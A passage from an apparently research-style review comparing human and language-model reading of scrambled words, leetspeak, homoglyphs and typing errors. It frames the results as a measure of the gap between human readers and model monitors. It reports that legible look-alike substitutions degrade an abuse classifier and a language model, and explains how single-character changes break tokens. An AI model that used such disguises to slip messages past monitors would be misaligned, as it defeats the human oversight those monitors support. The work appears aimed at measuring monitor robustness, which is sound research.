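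The 94 per cent figure measures legibility more directly than a comprehension score does, and it is probably a little low. The most common mistake was to pronounce a scrambled word exactly as it was spelled, and some readers who did this may have known what the word meant. The figures for text without spaces need more caution, because some readers may have run out of time. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, and Mirault and colleagues counted any word not yet spoken as an error. Reading seven words in four seconds requires a speed of 105 words a minute, and readers of unspaced text were slower than that on average.

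In a silent-reading version, a separate group rated the difficulty of each kind of text from 0 (very easy) to 100 (very difficult). Scrambled words scored 19 and missing spaces 30, but text with both scored 69, well above their sum.

Age makes little difference. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 young adults with 20 people aged 65 to 76. Both groups answered an average of 94 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. Participants then saw the sentences again and circled any word they didn't understand. Of the 40 participants, 31 circled no scrambled words and nobody circled more than two, although they circled nine out of ten random strings such as *eoynam*. They did better than the readers studied by Rayner and colleagues, half of whom reported words they hadn't understood. Seeing the sentences a second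 time probably helped.

Older readers lost more time than younger ones when the swapped letters were at the beginning of a word, and they lost that extra time when they went back over the text. In a second experiment, Warrington and colleagues corrected each scrambled word on screen as soon as the reader's eyes had passed it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. Older people evidently recognise scrambled words much as younger people do but may check them more carefully afterwards.

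Reading skill matters more in childhood than later. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge found that scrambled words disrupt children's reading for longer than adults', and that the disruption lasts longest in less skilled readers. In a study of Catalan schoolchildren that Lee and colleagues review, the better readers were also less likely to mistake *mohter* for *mother*. Recovering a word and noticing that it is misspelled are different abilities, and a good reader can have both.

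Lee and colleagues found that vocabulary, spelling and comprehension scores made almost no difference to the size of the transposed-letter effect in 100 adults. The participants were students and university staff with no known reading difficulties, so the result may not hold for adults who read poorly. Lee and colleagues mention earlier research in which adults with dyslexia benefited less from having the right letters in the wrong order. The figures for H from reading experiments come mostly from university students, and the general public may do worse.

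### Hebrew and English

Researchers have found versions of the transposed-letter effect in many languages. *Raeding with the fingres* lists English, Spanish, French and Thai among others, and notes a parallel effect from swapping whole characters in Japanese or Chinese. The ability to read scrambled text easily is less common across languages.

Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, tested people who spoke both Hebrew and English. Each word of a sentence appeared on a screen for 200 milliseconds, and participants then had to reproduce the sentence with the correct spelling. One English example was "My sitser accused me of litfing some skitrs from her closet". In English, participants reproduced 84 per cent of the target words when they were scrambled and 86 per cent when they weren't. In Hebrew, they reproduced 59 per cent when the words were scrambled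 and 84 per cent when they weren't. Perea, Gatt and colleagues report these figures in *Are all Semitic languages immune to letter transpositions?*, along with a follow-up experiment in which Velan and Frost scrambled Hebrew words of foreign origin and accuracy fell by only about 4 per cent. These words use the same alphabet as native Hebrew words, so the difference must come from the way native words are built.

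Most Hebrew and Arabic words consist of a root, usually three consonants, set into a pattern of other letters. Many roots contain the same three consonants in a different order, so anagrams are common, whereas in English they are mostly accidental. Lerner, Armstrong and Frost (2014) argue in *What can we learn from learning models about sensitivity to letter-order* that readers adapt to this. English readers can be imprecise about letter order because the letters alone nearly always identify the word, but Hebrew readers who do the same will often identify the wrong root. In terms of Bayes' rule, a scrambled word usually has one plausible source in English but may have several in Hebrew.

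Lerner and colleagues tested the argument on a small neural network that learned to connect spellings with meanings. They made up two vocabularies of 1,000 five-letter words, one with no anagrams and one in which half the words were anagrams of the other half. The network became stricter about letter order when it learned the vocabulary with anagrams, and training it on real English and Hebrew words produced a similar difference. The network had no built-in rule about Hebrew roots, so the frequency of anagrams may be enough to explain much of how people respond to changes in letter order.

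Hebrew readers seem to perceive letter order no more precisely than other readers. *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* reports that Hebrew and Arabic readers show the transposition priming effect when they only have to say whether two strings match. The effect disappears when they have to decide whether a string is a word, which is when they risk choosing the wrong root.

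Scrambled words aren't always hard to read in a language that builds words from roots. Maltese is related to Arabic and builds many words this way, but it uses the Latin alphabet, writes its vowels and has borrowed heavily from Italian and related languages. When Perea, Gatt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 Maltese students, the students reproduced 81.5 per cent of the scrambled words and 81.0 per cent of the intact ones. Because even closely related languages can differ, a platform can't use results from English to judge how legible a scrambled message is in another language, and testers need to measure H separately for each one.

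They also need to report how long their readers had. Velan and Frost's participants saw each word for a fifth of a second and couldn't look back. Warrington and colleagues gave people a second chance to study the sentences, who then understood nearly all the scrambled words. Someone skimming a feed is closer to Velan and Frost's participants, while someone who expects a message and wants to know what it says is closer to Warrington's and can make up for a bad scramble by spending more time on it.

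## How well people read digits and look-alike characters as letters

A message written in leetspeak that spread online in the 2000s claimed that people could read such sentences without great effort. Leetspeak should be harder to read than scrambled text, because it replaces some of a word's letters instead of only reordering them, and wrong letters slow people down far more than misplaced ones.

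### Priming with digits and symbols

In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras tested the claim on 52 Spanish-speaking students, none of whom knew leetspeak. In a lexical decision test with masked priming, they showed each prime for 50 milliseconds in slightly smaller type than the word that followed. The 240 real words had six to eight letters, and the leetspeak primes replaced at least three of those letters with digits (4 for A, 3 for E, 1 for I and 5 for S). The table gives the average response times to real words, in milliseconds.

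| Prime | Example before MATERIAL | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | MATERIAL | 651 | 558 |
| Look-alike digits | M4T3R14L | 655 | 563 |
| Look-alike symbols | MΔT€R!ΔL | 649 | 556 |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 668 | 607 |
| Other digits | M6T2R76L | not tested | 599 |
| Other symbols | M□T%R?□L | not tested | 581 |

In both experiments, M4T3R14L helped almost as much as the word itself. The comparison with M6T2R76L best measures the effect of resemblance, because it has digits in the same places but with the wrong shapes. Students responded 36 milliseconds faster after the look-alike digits. The difference was larger in the comparison with MOTURUOL, at 44 milliseconds, but wrong letters probably slow responses somewhat by suggesting other words. Look-alike symbols worked as well as digits, so the effect isn't specific to numbers.

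The real word's advantage of 4 or 5 milliseconds over its leetspeak version was not statistically significant, but an experiment with fewer than 30 students can easily miss a small difference. The size of the effects also varied a good deal. The difference between MATERIAL and MOTURUOL was 17 milliseconds in the first experiment and 49 in the second, although both used the same words and procedure.

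Two ordinary letters can also pass for one. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea showed students primes such as *docurnento*, where *rn* replaces the *m*, before the word *documento*, Spanish for "document". In the Tahoma font, students took 573 milliseconds to recognise the word after the correct spelling, 576 after *docurnento* and 595 after the control, *docusnento*. In Calibri, which puts more space between letters, the times were 604, 610 and 620. The look-alike's advantage over the control was 19 milliseconds in Tahoma but 10 in Calibri, so how easily people read disguised text depends partly on the font. Writers often can't choose the font on the recipient's device.

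Homoglyphs that look identical to the letters they replace need no such experiment, because they leave the word exactly as legible as before.

### Help from known words, or shape alone

Perea and colleagues attributed their results to top-down feedback. They proposed that the intact letters M, T, R and L begin to bring *material* to mind, and the half-recognised word then helps the reader read the 4 as an A.

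The team had already published a short account of the work in 2007. In *Response to Carreiras et al*, Dehaene and Cohen (2007) argued that similarity of shape could explain the finding. In their model of reading, some neurons respond to a letter by combining simpler features. A detector for A responds to two diagonal strokes and a crossbar, even if their positions vary slightly. A 4 has similar strokes, so it also activates the detector, perhaps a little less strongly, and recognition continues as usual.

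They also doubted that the digits had contributed anything. People recognise a word faster after seeing just some of its letters, so M, T, R and L might have been enough. To test this, they suggested comparing M4T3R14L with a prime that had gaps in place of the digits. The 2008 experiments had no such prime, but they did include a similar one, M□T%R?□L. Students responded 18 milliseconds more slowly after it than after M4T3R14L, so the digits probably did help.

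The dispute then moved to a matching task, in which people decide whether a second string is the same as the first. In 2009, Perea and other colleagues found that look-alike digits primed invented words (V35Z3D before VESZED), but look-alike letters didn't prime numbers (9ES7E2 before 935732). They suggested that letter strings, unlike digit strings, receive feedback.

*Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback* (Kinoshita and Lagoutaris, 2010) reports three results that don't fit this explanation. Single letters showed as much priming as three-letter words, although a single letter has no surrounding word to help. Numbers showed as much priming as invented words when the strings had four characters, and the two differed only when the strings had six. Six-letter strings that break the rules of spelling, such as OIAUEQ, behaved like numbers. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris attribute the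 difference to memory, because the matching task requires people to remember the first string, and six letters are easier to remember when they follow familiar patterns.

Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, later tested whether a look-alike letter works as well as a look-alike digit. They first checked that people confused the chosen digits and letters with the originals equally often, then used primes such as 484NDON and HRHNDON for *abandon*. The look-alike digits produced more priming than unlike digits (676NDON), but the look-alike letters had hardly any advantage over unlike ones (DWDNDON). Their explanation is that, in a task about words, an H that resembles an A can still be read as an H, and that reading competes with the intended one, whereas a 4 has no competing reading as a letter. This may be why leetspeak seems so much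 easier to read than text with wrong letters in it. However, look-alike letters do sometimes have an advantage, since Marcet and Perea report from earlier work that *dentjst* primed *dentist* better than *dentgst* did.

The newest evidence supports feedback, in which knowing a word helps readers make out its letters. *Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition* (Fernández-López, Solaja and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 240 Spanish speakers saw primes that were either printed normally or bent into waves, like the words that websites use to keep out bots. With common words, the correct prime saved 32 milliseconds when printed normally and 23 when distorted. With rare words, it saved 46 and 19. Distortion therefore reduced the benefit much less when the word was familiar, as feedback would predict. Familiarity made no such difference in a matching task,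 which people can do without recognising words.

These primes contained warped letters, not digits, so they are evidence about leetspeak only by analogy. A Bayesian account without feedback might also fit the results, since a common word has a higher prior probability and readers therefore need less evidence from its letters to recognize it. Either way, a familiar word should be easier to read in disguise than a rare name or new slang. Legibility figures (H) measured only on common words would then be too high for unusual ones.

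### Meaning, numbers and whole passages

Priming might reflect only the early processing of letters, so Lien, Allen and Martin (2014), in *Processing visual words with numbers*, tested whether readers also process the meaning. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 students and looked for the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word doesn't fit its context. Each student memorised a category, such as fruit, and then judged whether words such as *4PPL3* (apple) and *T4BL3* (table) belonged to it. On average, digits replaced 43 per cent of the letters in the leetspeak words.

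The voltage difference between words that fitted and words that didn't was 3.57 microvolts for normal spelling and 3.85 for leetspeak, and these values did not differ significantly. A mismatch can produce this response only if the reader has understood the word, so the students evidently understood the leetspeak. But they were 41 milliseconds slower with it and made slightly more errors, 8.5 per cent against 7.2.

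These error rates give a very rough idea of legibility. Someone who can't read a word can still guess the answer to a yes-or-no question and be right half the time, so the extra 1.3 percentage points of error would mean that about 2.6 per cent of the leetspeak words went unread. But the students had the advantages of being able to look at each word until they answered, knowing that digits would stand for letters, and knowing the category in advance.

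Readers still register a digit's numerical value when it replaces a letter, although Perea and colleagues had speculated in 2008 that they don't. García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues, in *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?*, showed 35 people two leetspeak versions of one word and asked which was in larger type. The digits were irrelevant to the answer, but people took 687 milliseconds when the larger digit was in the word in larger type and 709 when it was in the other word. Their error rate rose from 7.4 to 14.9 per cent. In a second experiment, people also answered slightly faster when the words were common, which suggests that they were processing each string both as a word and as a number.

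None of this involved reading a passage. A 50-millisecond prime can show that look-alike digits start to activate a word before the reader has time to work anything out, even if the reader has never learned leetspeak. But the plain version of the word follows at once, and the prime only speeds up the response to it, so the result doesn't show whether the reader could name the word from the look-alike version alone. The time saved therefore can't be converted into a value for H.

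The materials were also easy, since the words were fairly long and common, and half the letters in M4T3R14L are intact. Perea and colleagues suspected that the effect might shrink with several digits in a row or with nothing but digits. If the 41-millisecond delay that Lien and colleagues measured applied to every word of a longer text, someone who normally reads 255 words a minute would slow to about 217. That is only a guess, because sorting words into categories is a different task from reading sentences. Context might reduce the delay, and heavier leetspeak would surely increase it.

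### Asking people which words they can read

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called LEGIT for studying whether altered words are readable at all. They replaced some or all of the letters in 7,600 common English words, each 4 to 14 letters long, with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts. Image-processing software picked the replacements, which ranged from near-perfect copies to very loose resemblances.

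Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. They clicked on the one they found easier to read, or on a button for "equally legible" or "both unclear". The researchers ran three rounds and used the answers from each to make the next comparisons harder, so that more words would fall near the limit of legibility. The 150 workers who passed the quality checks produced about 30,000 judgments. In the test set, three people judged each pair. All three agreed on 49.1 per cent of pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6 per cent. The researchers removed the remaining pairs.

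They then trained models on two tasks. In the classification task, the model receives the original and one altered version and predicts whether people would find the altered version legible. In the ranking task, it predicts which of two versions people would prefer. The best model, which works from images of the words, chose the preferred version 86 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On classification it scored an F1 of 0.91. F1 combines precision, the share of words the model calls legible that people could read, with recall, the share of readable words that the model finds:

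F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model's F1 score is less impressive than it looks because the baseline reported with it is too low. Seth and colleagues list an F1 of 0.677 for a program that always answers "legible", but the precision, recall and accuracy of their other models are consistent only if about 70 per cent of the test words were legible. Always answering "legible" would then give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.82. The model still clearly beats this. It scored 0.96 on examples where all three workers agreed and 0.85 where only two did, so many of its errors were on words that people also disagreed about.

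Seth and colleagues tried to predict legibility from the share of letters replaced and how loosely the replacements resembled them, but this worked hardly better than calling every word legible. A model that works from bytes, without images, did much better, with an F1 of 0.89. It must have learned from its training text that certain characters stand in for others. But its rankings were right only 77 per cent of the time, so it was less accurate about how good each resemblance was.

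Seth and colleagues also tested whether legible changes fool other models. They altered 2,000 comments from a collection of Wikipedia discussions, using either LEGIT-style changes that their own model had screened for legibility or VIPER, an earlier method that substitutes similar characters. They gave the comments to Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language. The LEGIT-style changes lowered Detoxify's performance more than VIPER's did. One version of VIPER, which adds accents to letters, had almost no effect because Detoxify's tokenizer removes most accents. Another version did more damage at its heavier settings, but those settings made the text very hard to read.

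In a second test, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was given 1,000 altered words to restore, all of which workers had marked as legible. It restored fewer of these than it did when VIPER had altered the same words, even though nobody had checked that VIPER's versions were readable. This test comes closer to measuring the gap between human and machine reading than the Detoxify test, where nobody had read the altered comments and the only evidence of legibility was a model's prediction.

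Even in LEGIT, "legible" means that a worker clicked to say so. Nobody had to type the word, so a worwho confidently misread it would still count as having read it. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because a worker who sees *ban* can't know that the original was *man*. The side-by-side layout may also have helped workers, since if one version hides the start of a word and the other hides the end, they can read more from both than from either alone. Workers spent only about two seconds on each pair, which leaves little time for checking.

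Other features of the design lower the figure. The words appeared alone, and a sentence would often have supplied the missing clue, so Seth and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound on legibility in context. That would be right if the workers' clicks were accurate, but workers may have been too generous with some of them, so LEGIT could overstate legibility for some words and understate it for others.

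### A figure of 94 per cent

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, gave 20 people 30 texts each, with one to three changes per text. Some changes affected characters, such as a dropped, doubled or swapped letter, a common misspelling or a change of case. Others repeated a word, changed a verb's tense or made a verb disagree in number with its subject. On average, participants judged 94 per cent of the texts to be understandable and to have kept their meaning.

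But they could see the original beside each altered text. Someone who has just read "What is the primary language in Iceland?" will have no trouble with *lnaguage*, and can't easily tell whether they could have read it without the original. The 94 per cent is best treated as an upper limit on H for these texts. It also averages in repeated words and wrong tenses, which leave every letter intact and so provide little evidence about disguised text.

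The inflation may still be small. The changes were mild, and when Warrington and colleagues asked people to circle scrambled words they couldn't understand, without showing them the originals, most circled none. The participants also rejected many texts in the second part of the study, which had deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negation, or a changed word order. They found only 39 per cent of these still meaningful and consistent with the correct answer in the dataset, and 49 per cent no longer made sense to them.

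Showing participants the original probably had opposite effects on the two questions, because it makes damaged spelling easier to read but also makes a change of meaning easier to spot. Someone who sees only "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" would have no reason to suspect that the *not* was added. A single question about whether a text is "understandable and means the same" mixes these effects.

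### Robustness tests without readers

Many tests of language models don't include human readers. Researchers damage some text, measure how far a model's accuracy falls, and call the fall a lack of robustness. Suppose a model recovers the words in 50 per cent of heavily damaged sentences. The gap between people and the model is 0.45 if people recover 95 per cent, but −0.05 if they recover 45 per cent, which means the model does slightly better than they do. The model's score is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from it alone whether a gap exists.

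Nguyen and Chen (2023) also write in *FiRo* that it is unreasonable to expect people and models to give the same answer when damage may stop people from understanding a text. They note that experts disagree about how much damage readers can tolerate, so they tested their system at several levels of damage and advise caution about the results at the highest.

Some damage also leaves a text readable but changes its meaning. Nguyen and Chen give the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend", in which the second sentence contradicts the first. If one letter changes and the second sentence begins with "Tim", the contradiction may disappear. A model that then changes its answer has read the text correctly, but a test that keeps the old answer will mark it wrong. People would be marked wrong too, because they can't tell from the text that "Tim" was originally "Tom".

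For a fair comparison, people and models must read the same altered texts without seeing the originals. Participants should write down what they read, as the annotators of Wang and colleagues' Chinese characters did, because a typed answer reveals confident misreadings that a click would hide. They should also read some unaltered texts, since people make mistakes with those too. Practice is harder to control, because someone who has just read 50 leetspeak sentences has probably become better at it. The first few answers are therefore the best guide to how well a newcomer would do, and the later ones to how well a regular user would.

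## Whether language models recover damaged words

People read mild scrambles and light leetspeak well, so the gap between people and monitors depends mostly on how often a monitor recovers the same words. A model that takes text as input is at a disadvantage, because one wrong character in a word can change most of the input it receives for that word.

### How one character breaks up a token

Many language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. Before training, a program splits a large body of text into characters and finds the most frequent adjacent pair. It joins that pair into a new token, then searches again, treating the new token as a single unit. After tens of thousands of rounds, it has a vocabulary and an ordered list of joins. The tokenizer splits new text by applying these joins in order.

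Suppose that only five joins on the list matter for the word *garden*. (This list is invented to keep the example short.)

1. e + n → en
2. a + r → ar
3. d + en → den
4. g + ar → gar
5. gar + den → garden

The tokenizer starts with six separate letters, makes all five joins and ends with the single token *garden*. If the writer swaps two letters and types *gadren*, the first join still works because the *e* and the *n* remain next to each other. The second fails because a *d* now separates the *a* from the *r*, and the third fails because an *r* separates the *d* from *en*. The last two joins fail because they need pieces that the tokenizer never made.

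| Spelling | Joins that still work | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| garden | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | garden |
| gadren | 1 | g, a, d, r, en |
| g4rden | 1, 3 | g, 4, r, den |
| gаrden, with a Cyrillic *а* | 1, 3 | g, а, r, den |

A real tokenizer has many more joins and would probably produce a longer piece or two from *gadren*. But it builds each long token by joining shorter ones, so a single misplaced letter can prevent the long token from forming. The model's training data contained many sentences with *garden*, but seldom a *g* followed by *a* and *d* as separate tokens, and none of these tokens means much by itself. To recover the word, the model has to work out what the pieces spell together.

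### Early failures and remedies

Systems from before about 2022 often failed to recover damaged words. Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk reported such failures in their 2018 paper *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, where "natural noise" means the mistakes people really make. In the same year, Ji Gao and colleagues misled text classifiers with small changes to characters. Steffen Eger and colleagues later did the same with VIPER, a method that substitutes look-alike characters. Seth and colleagues compared VIPER with their own method.

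Sperduti and Moreo review the remedies that researchers tried, including training systems on noisy text to make damaged words more familiar. This approach grew into a shared effort, *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), which gathered 117 ways of altering text, such as adding typing errors, for training and testing models.

Another remedy was to correct the spelling before classifying the text. A spelling corrector from 2017 ignored the order of each word's inner letters, as Sperduti and Moreo's sorting method does. In 2019, another team ran text through this program before passing it to a classifier.

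Belinkov and Bisk's translation system ignored the order of all the letters in a word. It turned each letter into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, so scrambling a word didn't change the result, but *listen* and *silent* became identical. The method helps less with leetspeak, because replacing two of the six letters in *doctor* to make *d0ct0r* changes the average.

### Unscrambling on request

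GPT-4 had no such special design, yet it restored sentences in which every letter of every word was out of order. Cao and colleagues measured its success by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning *gadren* into *garden* takes two substitutions. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance to the original sentences by 95 per cent, so a sentence that was 40 edits from the original when scrambled would typically be 2 edits away when restored.

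This figure differs slightly from M, the model's recovery rate, because the last two edits might be only a missing comma and a capital letter, or they might turn *trail* into *trial* and change the meaning. Still, with an average this close to perfect, the model can't have failed often. Cao and colleagues note that people often struggle with text this heavily scrambled too, so the gap between people and GPT-4 was probably negative.

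In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT families on questions with scrambled text. The models were generally slightly less accurate than on plain text and used more tokens and time, and they had more trouble with mathematics than with simpler tasks. However, GPT-4 did up to 2.2 per cent better on one set of yes-or-no questions when the text was scrambled. Scrambling can hardly have made the questions easier to read, so the share of questions a model answers correctly is a poor measure of how many words it has recovered.

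### Letters or context

A model could recover a scrambled word from its letters, from the words around it, or from both. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tried to separate these by looking inside Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Wang, Gu and colleagues took the vector for the last piece of a scrambled word and compared it with the vector for the intact word at the same layer:

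score = (o · s) / (|o| |s|)

Here o is the vector for the original word and s is the vector for the scrambled word. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. To check that the score was meaningful, the researchers compared the model's predictions of what came next after the scrambled word with those after the intact word. The predictions usually differed more when the score was lower.

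The researchers used 7,556 passages, each containing a target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. They scrambled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the target's inner letters. Scrambling half, for instance, turned *relationship* into *relatinioshp*. Separately, they replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores.

At the start, the scrambled word's vector had nothing in common with the original's, however mild the scramble. The similarity score then rose from layer to layer. By the last layer, it was nearly perfect for words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled, but only about 0.5 for words with all of them scrambled. Removing the context made almost no difference. Certain attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, concentrated on the pieces of the scrambled word, and more of them became active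 as the scrambling increased. Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on a word's letters in a fairly fixed way, whereas people use context when the letters are not enough.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they measured each word before the model had read the words after it. Llama models process text from left to right, so the vector for a word contains no information about later words. A model that restores a whole sentence, as GPT-4 did for Cao and colleagues, has read the entire sentence before it starts writing. A score of 0.5 at the last piece of a word therefore doesn't mean that the model would fail to restore the word later. The choice of long words also favours letters over context, since few English words of ten letters or more could be confused with another after scrambling.

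Scrambling the middle letters of a short word can make it ambiguous, because another word may have the same first and last letters and the same letters between them. *Trial* and *trail* are one such pair, and *there* and *three* are another. Sperduti and Moreo found 1,094,782 different words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of text, and 1,372 of them, or about 0.1 per cent, had at least one such match.

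A reader meets these words far more often than that percentage suggests, because some of them, such as *from* and *there*, are very common. Each occurs 1,828 times in the corpus on average, and together they account for about 2.5 million occurrences, or one word in forty. If the first and last letters can move too, so that *how* also becomes identical to *who*, the share rises to more than one word in three.

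Sperduti and Moreo tested how often context distinguishes a word from its anagram. They hid each ambiguous word from BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words, and checked whether it gave the right word a higher probability than the anagram. It did so 96.58 per cent of the time when the two words had the same first and last letters, and 97.01 per cent when any letter could move. If BERT's mistakes were the only source of error, fewer than one in a thousand of all words would be wrong in the first case and about one in a hundred in the second.

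In this test, BERT probably used the context to choose between words such as *from* and *form*. Always choosing the more common word might also work well, since *from* is much more frequent than *form*, but BERT's accuracy had almost no correlation with a word's frequency. However, the surrounding words were spelled normally in the test. In a fully scrambled message, the words that provide the context are scrambled too.

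Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch: one on ordinary Wikipedia text, one on text with the inner letters of each word sorted alphabetically, and one on text with all the letters of each word sorted. The second and third did worse on standard language tests, but by less than the researchers had expected. English is evidently redundant enough that a model can learn much of it from text that doesn't preserve the spelling of words.

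### Typing errors that nobody mentions

A monitor usually has to label a message, or do some other task with it, without being asked to unscramble it. Several tests from 2026 resemble this situation more closely, because they added typing errors to ordinary questions and measured how often the models still answered correctly.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added, removed, replaced and swapped letters in English questions at three levels of severity. The table shows the results at the most severe level. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-choice questions. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. All scores are percentages.

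| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, damaged | IFEval, clean | IFEval, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 50.1 | 56.0 | 37.7 |

A model that guessed every answer on MMLU would score 25 per cent, so a weak model has less to lose than a strong one. A fairer comparison uses the share of the score above chance that the damage removes:

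share lost = (clean − damaged) / (clean − chance)

ChatGPT-5.2 lost 8 per cent of its score on clean questions (4.9 / 60.7), DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 11 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B lost 15 and Llama-3-8B lost 43. The two large models lost less than the two small ones. But Qwen and Llama are about the same size and had the same score on clean questions, so size can't explain why Llama lost nearly three times as much as Qwen.

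On IFEval, the strongest model lost the most points, possibly because these instructions depend on details that a typing error can destroy. If an instruction asks for an answer containing the word *garden* and an error changes that word to *gadren*, a model that copies *gadren* fails the check. By contrast, when another model judged the quality of freely written answers, ChatGPT-5.2's score fell only from 92.2 to 91.4 per cent.

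*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) came closest to testing cheap monitors. It tested 41 models with at most 9 billion parameters on short requests to a voice assistant, such as one to set an alarm. Each model had to choose one of 60 labels and could write at most 20 tokens. Putting everything in lower case did not change the scores, and swapping neighbouring words lowered them by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Typing errors lowered the scores of the 28 more capable models by 1.3 to 25.9 points.

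Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, while its predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is the same size and had the best score on clean requests, lost 11.7. A new round of training can evidently matter more than size. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers damaged the 500 requests only once, and another random set of errors might change the order of the models. The model with the largest loss was also designed to reason at length before answering, and 20 tokens may have been too few for it.

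Another English test found no clear link between size and resistance to errors. Kodavali and Singh (*LANTERN*, 2026) altered up to half the words in multiple-choice questions for 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest losses from typing errors were about 10 per cent, and a few models did slightly better on some damaged questions than on clean ones. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most on MMLU. Kodavali and Singh suspect that it saw too few errors in training, which relied largely on filtered web pages and text written by other models. They tested no larger models, so the result may not hold for models the size of ChatGPT-5.2.

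### Errors in Korean and Japanese

Korean puts two or more letters, called jamo, into each syllable block. A typist enters them one at a time, so a slip can break a block into loose letters or turn it into another valid block, as when 감 (*gam*) loses its last letter and becomes 가 (*ga*). In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) introduced such errors into 5 to 25 per cent of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions. They tested four models with 2.4 billion to 7.8 billion parameters, whose scores fell by up to 10 percentage points.

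When letters within a block changed places, the larger of two EXAONE models lost more than the smaller. Averaged over all levels of damage, the larger model's score fell from 47.2 to 41.4 per cent and the smaller one's from 41.9 to 38.4. These losses are 26 and 21 per cent of their scores above chance. For the other three errors inside a block, the two models lost almost equal shares. Lee and Lee are therefore right that size gave no protection here, although the larger model was only three times the size of the smaller. They also found that errors inside a block did more harm than missing spaces in two much larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Large models therefore have the weakness too, but ranking the errors by harm can't show whether they have less of it.

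Missing spaces hardly affected the Korean scores, even at the highest level of damage. Mirault and colleagues found that missing spaces make reading harder for French readers, so models may handle this kind of damage better than people do.

Typing errors can do more damage in Japanese, because typists usually spell out a word in Latin letters and software converts it into Japanese characters. Someone who means to type *sanka* (participation) but enters *sanak* may get three unrelated characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) made errors of this kind in a tenth of the eligible words of 384 questions. The average accuracy of 11 models, with between 0.5 billion and 20 billion parameters, fell from 60.9 per cent to 56.2 when they swapped two keystrokes and to 54.2 when they replaced one. The smallest model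 lost the fewest points only because its accuracy was already close to chance. It lost about a fifth of its score above chance, as much as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS did when one keystroke was replaced.

These errors are weak evidence about disguised text, because a Japanese reader might not recover the words either. A more relevant change replaced ordinary Latin letters and digits with full-width ones, which look similar but are wider and have their own code points. This made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 61.0 per cent. Full-width letters are common in Japanese writing, so the models had probably learned what they stand for, or their tokenizers may have converted them to ordinary letters. A Cyrillic *а* in the middle of an English word is much rarer, so a model may have had less chance to learn what it means there.

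### Decoding and coping

GPT-4 restored scrambled text almost perfectly in 2023, yet newer models performed worse on text with typing errors in 2026. This is partly because the two kinds of damage differ. Scrambling keeps all the letters, whereas a typing error can delete a letter or replace it with a wrong one. The small models in the 2026 tests were also weaker than GPT-4 in most respects.

The task also differs, because a model asked to restore a sentence can write it out and use what it has already written to work out the rest. Lee and Lee's models normally had to answer immediately with a letter, in at most eight tokens. Telling the models that the question might contain typing errors barely helped, and it made one of the four worse on every kind of error.

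Letting the models reason first helped more. In one of Lee and Lee's examples, a question with loose letters scattered through it asks which of four devices does not put data into a computer. Qwen3-4B wrongly chose the digitizer when it had to answer at once. When it could reason, it wrote out the question in correct Korean, went through the four devices and correctly chose the plotter. Lee and Lee chose this example because the model succeeded, and the averages are less impressive. Reasoning also improved scores on clean questions, so in three of the four models the gap between clean questions and those with letters out of order widened. Much of the benefit came from better answers in general rather than better reading of the damaged text.

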